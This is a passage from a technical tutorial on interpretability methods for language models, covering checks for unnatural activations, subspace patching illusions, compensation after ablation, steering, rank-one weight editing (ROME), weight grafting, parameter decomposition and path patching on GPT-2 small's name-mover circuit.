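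### Measuring the distance from natural activations

The ordinary distance between an edited activation and the natural ones ignores how much each direction normally varies. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Here a is the edited activation, μ is the mean of the natural activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary, separately and together. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Starting from the mean, changing only the first entry by 5 gives D = 0.5, which is unremarkable, while changing only the second by 5 gives D = 5, which natural activations would hardly ever reach. A reasonable threshold is the distance that 95 percent of natural activations stay below, measured on activations not used to compute μ and Σ. The method needs a lot of data. For the residual stream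 of GPT-2 small, Σ has no inverse unless it is computed from at least 769 activations, and a reliable estimate takes many more.

The *reward-lens* library checks whether a patched activation is far from the natural ones. If it is, the library labels it harmless when its effect on the output is small and pernicious when the effect is large. These labels are questionable because a large effect would also be expected if the hypothesis were correct, and a small effect may become large in another context.

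The Mahalanobis distance D can also miss an unnatural activation, because it treats the natural activations as a single cloud around their mean μ. Mean ablation sets the activation to μ, so D is 0, the best possible value, even if the natural activations for the weekdays lie on a circle, with none near its centre μ. Measuring the distance to the nearest few natural activations would reveal the problem.

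Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used simpler measures to check whether their edits produced unnatural states. They studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer, for example as "almost certain". They steered, patched and mean-ablated activations, and found evidence that the model stores its confidence at the line break after the answer, before the prompt has asked for a rating. They then computed the cosine similarity between the edited and the original activation and the ratio of their lengths. The cosines were above 0.99 and the ratios between 0.91 and 1.10. Among pairs of natural activations, the middle 90 percent had cosines of about 0.997 to 1.000 and ratios of about 0.90 to 1.11.

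Kumaran and colleagues describe the edits as well within the natural range. This holds for patching, mean ablation and the weaker of the two steering strengths compared. But with the stronger steering, the cosines were 0.992 to 0.995, lower than for at least 95 percent of natural pairs.

Even a cosine inside the natural range would be weak evidence that an edited activation is natural. Natural activations at this token have cosines so close to 1 because they share a large common component, which hides smaller differences. Suppose this component has length 100, and an edit adds 5 in a direction along which natural activations never vary. The cosine is then 0.999 and the ratio of lengths 1.001, so the edit passes both checks although the model never reaches that state by itself. An edit that stays close to natural activations by any measure can still mislead, because even a short step can activate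 a unit that is normally silent. A large edit can also be harmless if it goes in a direction that later layers ignore.

The controls in the same study are better evidence. Corrupting the answer changed the activations at the line break and at the next token by similar amounts. Restoring the activations at the line break recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. Kumaran and colleagues also copied activations between questions. Copying from a question on which the model had the opposite confidence shifted its rating towards the rating for that question, and the shift was larger than the disruption caused by copying from a question with similar confidence. General damage would not produce this pattern. The controls don't rule out a specific pathway that only the edit activates.

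### Subspace edits and unused pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a search for a subspace can find such a pathway. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, but the rest of the network does not use it. The second is always 0, although the network would output its value if it changed. The network therefore does not use the concept at this site.

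Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the concept, (1, 0), into one without it, (0, 0). The source's value along v is 0.707 and the base's is 0, so the result is

(0, 0) + (0.707 − 0) × (0.707, 0.707) = (0.5, 0.5).

The output rises from 0 to 0.5 because v combines the first coordinate, where the inputs differ, with the second, which affects the output. The rise wrongly suggests that the network reads the concept from v. Patching either coordinate alone leaves the output at 0, and so does patching both, because the output for (1, 0) is also 0.

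Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. They expect to find both in most MLPs. An MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output, and some of these dimensions are likely to vary with the concept. In the sentences about Mary and John, DAS found a direction among the neurons of one MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found almost no role for that MLP in their circuit analysis. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream for the order of the names, and this one passed further tests.

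Patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes the output by −0.5, so one could also describe the example as a concept with two real pathways whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model should contain a pair of perfectly balanced pathways.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and that a good method should find them. Nothing prevents the activations that real inputs produce from varying along directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a correct subspace will usually include some of these directions.

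Their main technical objection concerns the test for an illusion. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the next matrix ignores and a part that it uses, and patch along the used part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is

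0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

Both sides agree that unit 3, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. The used part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the used part raises it only to 1.8. The used part keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so a direction that both sides consider correct fails the test.

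The 20 percent comes from the used part being shorter than 1. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales this part to length 1, and they expect this to make the shortfall worse. In this network, rescaling instead removes the shortfall, since patching along the rescaled part gives 5, the full effect. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 percent, twice as much as the correct direction. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network, with or without rescaling, so the objection stands.

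Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. For the order of the names, directions in the MLPs had an IIA of 0 to 4.2 percent, while a direction in the residual stream reached about 70 percent. By the usual standard for DAS, the search in the MLPs had failed. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the fall in the logit difference, and a fall of 46.7 percent corresponded to an IIA of only 4.2 percent. In an extreme case, moving the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer.

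In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This test can support only the hypothesis that the model gives the source's answer, which would be true of almost any model. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

These are good reasons to distrust the test and require a high IIA on new inputs. But a high IIA doesn't rule out the problem in the two-coordinate example, where the edit changes the output through a coordinate that never changes on real inputs. The finding there is correct about what the network could do, but wrong as an explanation of how it answers ordinary text.

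A researcher who has found a subspace in this way can make two further measurements. The first is the effect of patching the whole component. If this has no effect but patching a small part of the component does, the part may work through an unused pathway, or two pathways may cancel each other. The second is how much natural activations vary along the direction that produces the effect. If they hardly vary, the direction can't carry much information about the input. Makelov and colleagues report that searching in the residual stream also helps, because it is less prone to this problem than searching in the neurons of an MLP.

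### Compensation after an ablation

As the backup heads in GPT-2 small show, a part can matter even if ablating it changes little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Suppose one layer adds 2 to the logit difference m, a later layer adds 1, and everything else adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. After a researcher ablates the first of these layers, the later one adds 2.5 instead of 1, and m falls only to 3. The effect of the ablation is

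−2 (the lost contribution) + 1.5 (the change in later layers) = −0.5,

so the ablation makes the layer look a quarter as important as its direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues found the effect in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards it for having substitutes. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token, which could produce some compensation without any substitute. If a late MLP removes 40 percent of the top token's lead, a lead of 5 becomes 3. If an ablation cuts the lead before the MLP from 5 to 3, the final lead is 1.8, so it drops by 1.2 instead of 2.

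One can detect compensation by holding the outputs of all later parts at their values from the normal run during the ablation. In the first example, m then falls by the full 2. Letting the later parts respond again shows which of them change their output and by how much. The ablation with later parts held fixed measures what the part normally adds directly to the answer, while the ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without it. A layer that compensates only after an ablation may play no role on ordinary text.

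Direct contributions can't replace interventions because they leave out everything a part does through later layers. The *reward-lens* paper compared both measures in two models that score the quality of answers, using about 695 pairs of answers for each model. The average rank correlation between a part's direct contribution and its effect when patched was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. The paper suggests redundant pathways as a plausible reason.

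Redundancy can hide a part's contribution even if no other part changes its behaviour, as in the earlier OR example. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments on Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering. Mean ablation at the line break after the answer had no more effect than mean ablation at the next token, but restoring the line break's activations in a corrupted run brought back much of the model's confidence. Probes could also decode the confidence from the reasoning text, especially near its end, so the model could probably use other copies of this information.

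Blocking attention in Gemma gave a similar result. With a long prompt, preventing the last token from attending to the line break had no more effect than a control. Preventing every token after the line break from attending to it changed about 20 percent of the ratings, compared with about 10 percent for the control. When only the last token was blocked, the information probably reached it through the tokens in between. Before calling a part irrelevant, a researcher should therefore ablate its likely substitutes along with it.

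### Steering that bypasses the variable

Steering adds a direction to an activation and often changes the answer as intended. The edit may have changed a variable that the model goes on to compute with, or it may only have pushed the model towards certain words. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested which of these had happened in a task where they knew what each variable should do next (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*).

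They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they edited the residual stream as if the bit had the other value, but left the written text alone. They confined the edit to a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register. If the model computes from the register, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

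The edit worked in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules for the moves and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for equally large subspaces chosen at random. Two controls show that the edit supplied a state rather than a finished answer. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited state but changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in the activation from a real sequence that had reached the edited state but continued with a different move. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the move in its own prompt 80 percent of the time and the copied sequence's continuation 20 percent. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the edit worked in 93 and 94 percent of cases.

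They then compared this with function vectors, a common form of steering. To make one for translation, a researcher gives the model prompts with correct examples, such as "dog" paired with "perro", and averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. Adding this average to the model's activations on a prompt with wrongly paired examples can make it translate correctly. In the task with moves, a function vector produced the intended next state 64 percent of the time, not far below the register edit's 80 percent. But at most 13 percent of the vector's squared length lay within the register's subspace, so comparing only the answers would not have shown how different the two edits were.

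In ordinary language tasks nobody knows the register, so Shih and colleagues tested whether steering recreates the activation the model has when the examples are correct. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate from English to Spanish. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation in the chosen layer and every later layer with the one from the correct prompt. This gave the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. It also raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative answer, and the table shows how much of that gain other edits achieved.

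| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it didn't work by restoring the natural activation at that layer. In Llama, its direction mattered, since vectors of the same length in other directions did little or made things worse. In Qwen, three other vectors, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the correct one.

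These experiments cover one task, one layer and the last token in each model. The wrongly paired examples remained in the prompt, and later layers could still attend to them, which may be why restoring the activation once had so little effect. The model may also represent the relevant variable at another token or compute it in a later layer. The state-tracking task is unusual because Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write down its state. Their test could still work elsewhere. After editing a supposed variable, a researcher would change the next operation and check whether the answer changes with it.

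### Damage to neighbouring behaviour

An edit that achieves its aim can also have unintended effects on other behaviour. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in *PatchBench* for steering that makes models refuse harmful requests. They call the method activation patching, but it adds directions and doesn't swap activations between runs. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a usable answer to a harmful request. For each request, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, five harmless questions with the same structure, and five harmless questions with the same key words. A precise repair should make the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones.

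One study tested four steering methods on four models. Conditional activation steering, which applies the refusal direction only if the prompt triggers it, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused from 31.2 to 81.5 percent. But it also cut the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered, from 97.1 to 70.8 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that researchers often use to check for side effects, fell by only 0.07 percentage points. In Gemma 3 4B, applying the refusal direction to every prompt cut the share of these harmless requests answered from 98.8 to 28.4 percent.

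An edit can cause little of this damage. In the smallest Qwen model, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful requests from 40.1 to 92.5 percent, while the share of similar but harmless requests answered fell only from 98.6 to 94.2 percent. In Mistral 7B, the same method lowered that share by only 3.4 points, but the score on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by 10.3 points. Testing only similar prompts or only general ability can miss damage that the other test would reveal.

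The kind of damage also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama refused many harmless questions that had the same structure as a harmful one, but few that only shared its words. A test set containing only harmless questions with alarming words would have missed most of these refusals. The automatic classifier used to identify refusals agreed with human judges 92.6 percent of the time and missed more refusals than it wrongly flagged, so the models may have answered a slightly smaller share of the harmless questions than these figures show.

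## Intervening on weights instead of activations

The edits described so far change activations, so each lasts for a single run. If a researcher copies a head's output from the corrupted sentence into the clean one and the model answers "John", the model still runs normally on the next sentence. An edit to the weights changes how the model computes its activations and applies to every token of every text until someone reverses it.

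Take a matrix W that turns an input vector x into an output Wx. An activation edit overwrites Wx with another vector at one site. A weight edit replaces W with W + D, which changes the output by Dx, so the size of the change depends on x. In the simplest case D has rank one, meaning that two vectors u and v define it, with D = u vᵀ and

Dx = (v · x) u.

Here v · x is the sum of the products of matching entries of v and x. The edit adds u to the output in proportion to how strongly x points along v, so the output doesn't change when x is at right angles to v.

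Editing activations can show whether the model uses the information at a site on a particular input, while editing weights can show what a part of the model does with any input it receives. The two overlap in one case, when steering adds the same vector at every token of every text, because this amounts to changing one of the model's constant terms, which are also weights.

### Removing weights

The simplest weight edit sets some weights to zero. Zeroing the part of the output matrix that applies to one attention head has the same effect as zero ablation of that head at every token. To imitate mean ablation, a researcher would also add the head's average output to the layer's constant term.

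Removing weights also affects the computation at tokens that have nothing to do with the question. Suppose a head detects at the second "John" that the name is repeated, and does something else at "store". Deleting its weights disrupts both, so a fall in the logit difference doesn't show which one mattered.

### Writing a new fact with a rank-one edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known weight edit, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Their noise experiments had suggested that MLPs in the middle layers help recall facts at the last token of the subject. They proposed that these MLPs work as key-value stores. In their account, when the model reads "The Space Needle is in", the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" form a key k, and the MLP's second matrix W maps k to a value, Wk, that carries facts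 about the building. To test this, they changed W so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris.

Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and the columns of V the values it should return. The derivation assumes that W minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The edited matrix W′ should keep the same error as small as possible while also satisfying W′k = v for the new pair. The standard method for minimising under a constraint adds an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier) and gives

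W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves (W′ − W) C = Λ kᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Inserting this into W′k = v determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), up to a constant factor that cancels out. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

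A two-dimensional example shows the edit's side effects. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W leaves every input unchanged before the edit. The new pair is k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Then v − Wk = (0, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1, so Λ = (0, 1), and the edit adds (0, 1) times the input's first entry to the output. The key (1, 0) now gives (1, 1), as intended. But the input (1, 1) now gives (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), because its first entry is also 1.

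The covariance is meant to limit this. Suppose the text sample contained just two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, −1), and for an input (a, b) the edit adds (a − b) × (0, 1) to the output.

| Input | Output before | After, with C = identity | After, with C from the two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
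| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The edit now leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged but changes the output for (0, 1), an input that never occurred in the sample. A real layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so no edit can leave the outputs for all the other keys unchanged. The formula minimizes the total unintended change on text like the sample, but the edit may cause more on other text.

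To edit a language model this way, the researcher first has to find k and v. For k, Meng and colleagues averaged the neuron values at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. For v, they used gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". This search edits activations, and the formula then writes the result into the weights.

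"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the true one, how often it still did so when the prompt was reworded, and how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects, such as other places in Seattle.

| Edit | New answer | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
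| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The last column is the important control. An older benchmark checked for side effects on unrelated facts, and all seven editing methods scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent on that check, close to the unedited model's 24.2. Fine-tuning passed even though it badly damages the model's answers about similar subjects.

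ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, which requires a separate edit. The model can also make up details that fit an edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

These results show that the output of one MLP can control the answer and that its weights can hold a new association. They don't show that the original fact was stored there, since any output that works can be chosen as v. Whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit is a separate question. The experiments in *CounterMoral* (2026), on editing moral judgements, used a software toolkit's default layer instead of one chosen by tracing.

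### Grafting weights between models

Fine-tuning provides another source of weights to write in. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, trained models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together, and then asked which of the changed weights the models use to recall these facts. (The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Multiple Streams of Knowledge Retrieval*.)

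They run the original model but switch to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens, either for the whole model or only for chosen matrices:

weights of part c at token t = fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1, and original weights if γ_c(t) = 0.

Exchanging the weights while the model works through the text confines the edit to particular tokens, which an ordinary weight edit can't do.

Activation patching can't easily separate a part that retrieves a fact from one that only passes it on. Both would have the fact in their output, and patching copies the output. With grafting, a researcher can vary a part's weights and its input separately:

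| | Input from the original model | Input from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Normal run of the original model | Can the old weights use new information? |
| Fine-tuned weights | Can the new weights find the fact themselves? | The output that patching would copy |

Both mixed cases worked for some models and sentences. Given the prompt "Zendaya co-starred with", the model can sometimes still name the right co-star when only the tokens of "Zendaya" get the fine-tuned weights. The new weights must then have added the fact while processing her name, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment. The model can also sometimes retrieve the fact at the last token when only that token gets the fine-tuned weights, although nothing earlier in the run contained the fact. They call this recall.

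Nief and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five. Grafting at both the name and the last token nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Grafting everywhere except those two places left accuracy close to zero, so at least one of the two pathways is necessary. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. When they fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, they found the same pattern, though each pathway alone was weaker.

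Finding which matrices perform the recall required a model that had learned the task but not the facts. The experiment relied on an earlier finding that models trained on "A starred with B" don't learn "B starred with A". One model was trained on each pair in a single order, and the other on both orders. In Gemma and Llama, moving only the attention output matrices and the MLPs at the last token from the second model to the first recovered nearly as much as moving all the attention weights and the MLPs. The weights that determine where to attend thus seem to have learned the form of the question, while the other matrices learned the answers. Geva and colleagues had found that disabling attention did more harm than disabling MLPs. The results are compatible, because disabling attention also removes the general skill that both fine-tuned models share.

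Grafting can also produce unnatural activations, because the fine-tuned weights receive inputs from a model they weren't trained with. The blended model sometimes gave most of its probability to words like "the". A failed graft is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. The method also needs two versions of a model, so it can explain what fine-tuning changed but not how the original model acquired its abilities. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a later essay by a contributor to the grafting work, argues that a finer intervention isn't automatically more valid, and that people still have to check whether it changes what they think it changes.

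### Decomposing weights into components

ROME and grafting change parts that the researcher has picked in advance, whereas parameter decomposition is meant to find the parts that the weights naturally divide into. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. A more scalable successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, followed the same year. Both were mainly tried on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to extend the approach to a complete small language model.

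VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components and a small remainder:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each component reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network predicts, for each token, how important each component is, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Ablating a component means multiplying it by

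m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g_c = 1 always stays whole. One with g_c = 0 can be removed completely, partly or not at all, and one with g_c = 0.2 can shrink to a fifth of its size. Training then minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the KL divergence from the original output when the r_c are random
- the same divergence when an adversary picks the r_c that do the most harm
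- the total importance of all components, so that few count as important on any token
- a penalty on components that are important on many tokens, which encourages the method to split up unrelated functions
- the size of the remainder Δ

VPD requires the model's output to stay the same whichever unimportant components are removed, which is much stricter than requiring it to stay the same when all of them are removed at once. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as important. The stricter requirement also rules out decompositions that have a separate component for every training text, built to give the right output on that text alone, and count all the others as unimportant. Such a decomposition would match the model perfectly when all the unimportant components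 are removed, yet explain nothing about how the model works. It fails VPD's requirement because its output changes when some of the unimportant components are left in.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use. An average of 205 were needed per token. With all components present and only the remainder missing (the part of the matrices that the components don't capture), the model's prediction error, measured as its average negative log-probability for the next token, was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the important components raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02. This increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached this level after about a tenth of its training.

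Results were worse in the adversarial test, which searched for harmful combinations. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160, so removing some sets of supposedly unimportant components wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is an unreasonable requirement, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from unused parts, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

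The choice of ablation matters here too. In one case, the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Keeping only the components needed when all others are removed at once left a circuit of 14 that predicted the bracket correctly, but it failed completely when an adversary could switch other components partly back on. In a larger circuit, removing the attention outputs of layer 1 left the bracket's probability at about 1 when all components outside the circuit were absent. In the adversarial test, the same removal cut the probability to 0.021, close to the 0.015 it produced in the original model.

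They also say that working on weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations, but this is only partly true because deleting a component replaces its output with zero. In layer 3 of the same example, removing all but one of the circuit's attention output components lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because it sets the usual size of the activations, not because it carries information about brackets.

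Later in 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tied weight components to activation features. Their method, ASPD, trains one sparse list of numbers that both reconstructs the activations, as in a sparse autoencoder, and switches the weight components on and off. ASPD trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they decompose, whereas VPD uses the model's final output. This let them work on larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B, although they decomposed only one matrix in each of the two larger ones.

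Cao and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick out, from five texts, the one on which a component was not active. Guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. Accuracy for ASPD's components was 68 percent in GPT-2 small, 62 in Gemma-2-2B and 57 in Qwen, compared with 37, 20 and 22 for VPD's. They also deleted the components that most affected a chosen activation feature and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in others. In Qwen, this ratio was 6.7 times as high for ASPD's components as for the same number of randomly chosen ones, and 0.9 times as high for VPD's. A better-tuned VPD might do better, since Cao and colleagues ran it themselves on one matrix at a time and its developers had designed it for whole models.

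A decomposition of all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small identified components for the task with Mary and John. One component, in an early head, responds to repeated names and feeds into a later head that steers attention away from the repeated name. Deleting one query component and one key component from the later head largely removed its characteristic attention pattern. This begins to explain why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs do not explain. Several similar components are still only partly understood.

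### Weight components or activation features

The main argument for weight components is that any combination of them is a set of weights that the same architecture could have, while a transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider network that may compute things differently. Weight components also handle attention well. In the four-layer model, one query component and one key component together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, a mechanism that head-by-head analysis would split up. VPD still used about 6,500 to 7,000 components with up to eight times as much capacity, whereas transcoders kept adding narrower features as they grew.

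However, a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and the training objective determines which one is used. The network that predicts importance could also do some of the computation itself, much as a powerful alignment map can. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network's layers contain about 400 million weights, six times as many as the model it helps to explain, and unlike that model, it has access to later tokens. The adversarial ablations limit this risk, but the model fails the harder ones.

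Direct comparisons don't settle whether it is better to decompose weights or activations. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its standard training, but the advantage disappeared when all of them trained on the same objective. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of their decomposition, and in Qwen, transcoders gave about as readable components as ASPD did. For now, features and neurons are the more practical units in large models. Weight components are most attractive for attention and for claims that should hold across many inputs.

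Editing weight components doesn't yet give better results than training a LoRA, a small change to a weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that is active on the first character of emoticons and redirected its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, like ":o". A LoRA on the same matrix caused fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only 10 examples, it did better than the component edit near emoticons but worse on other text. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, since few behaviours have such a clean component.

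### When to edit weights

A weight edit is the right test for a claim about a rule the model applies to many inputs, about what fine-tuning changed, or about whether a part computes something or merely passes it on. It is also the right choice if the aim is a lasting change. An activation edit is more direct and affects less if the question is which information the model used on one sentence.

Because a weight edit acts everywhere, most of the controls concern inputs other than the one it was made for:

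- Test inputs that resemble the target. For a rank-one edit, the formula predicts which ones will change: those with a large value of x · C⁻¹k.
- Test other wordings and the reversed question, to see whether the edit changed a fact or just a response to one phrase.
- Make a random edit of the same size and rank, or delete the same number of randomly chosen components.
- Apply the edited weights at one token at a time, if the claim says where in the text they matter.
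- For a graft, also graft everything except the proposed parts, and use a model that has learned the task without the facts.
- Delete components partly and in different combinations, since a circuit that survives only one kind of deletion may be incomplete.

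## Searching for the place to intervene

After choosing a kind of unit and a replacement value for the sentences about Mary and John, a researcher still has to find which units in GPT-2 small matter. Patching units one at a time takes 144 runs per pair of inputs for the attention heads and 36,864 for the MLP neurons. Testing every possible set of heads would take 2^144 runs, or about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to run.

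The researcher may also want to know which parts pass information to which others. The residual stream connects every head and MLP to all earlier parts. A head uses its input to compute queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. If the query, key and value inputs are counted separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Search methods differ mainly in how they avoid testing each connection individually, and in which combinations they miss as a result.

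### From layers to connections

A search usually goes from coarse units to fine ones:

1. Fix the behaviour, the pairs of inputs and the output measure, and set some pairs aside for the final test.
2. Patch the whole residual stream at each layer and token. For the sentence about Mary and John this takes 12 × 14 = 168 runs, or only 60 with the standard pair, because nothing differs before the tenth token.
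3. Where the effect appears or disappears, patch single heads and MLPs, and then neurons if necessary.
4. Test the connections between the parts that matter.
5. Repeat the most important tests on the pairs set aside.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) searched in roughly this order for where language models prepare a rhyme. The models had to complete couplets whose first line ended in a word like "fright". Ma and Rui copied in the residual stream at one layer and one token from a run with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line then used that rhyme. They tried two tokens, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break started to work at about the same depth and reached a success rate of 63 percent at layer 33. In Qwen3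 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break did almost nothing in any layer, although probes could decode the rhyme at that token.

They then patched the heads in layers 27 to 45 of Gemma one at a time at the line break and found no measurable effect. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyming word, and patched the highest-ranked ones together. The top three had almost no effect, but the top five changed the rhyme in 46 percent of cases, so if they had patched only single heads, they would have concluded that no head mattered. When they changed only the route from the rhyming word through these five heads to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57 percent of cases.

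These figures come from five pairs of lines, and the 63 percent result at layer 33 has a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78 percent. Ma and Rui picked that layer because it scored highest on the same five pairs, so 63 percent is probably a little too high.

### Patching a single path

Patching a head's output changes everything that depends on it, so the result doesn't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Path patching separates the two. It tests the effect of one part, the sender, on another, the receiver:

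1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a new one, and save all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the new sentence, but hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the saved input, and let everything after it respond.

For example, head A might add 1 directly to the logit difference m and cause head B to add another 2. Replacing A's output everywhere lowers m by 3. Patching only the path from A to the logits lowers it by 1, and patching only the path from A to B lowers it by 2.

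### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace how the model does the task, working backwards from its answer. They made new sentences by replacing only the names in the originals with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

Wang and colleagues began with the heads that affect the logits directly from the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from 0) lowered m the most. These heads attend mainly to the right name. To test whether the heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through each head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. For these three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.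 They called these heads name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised m, because these heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

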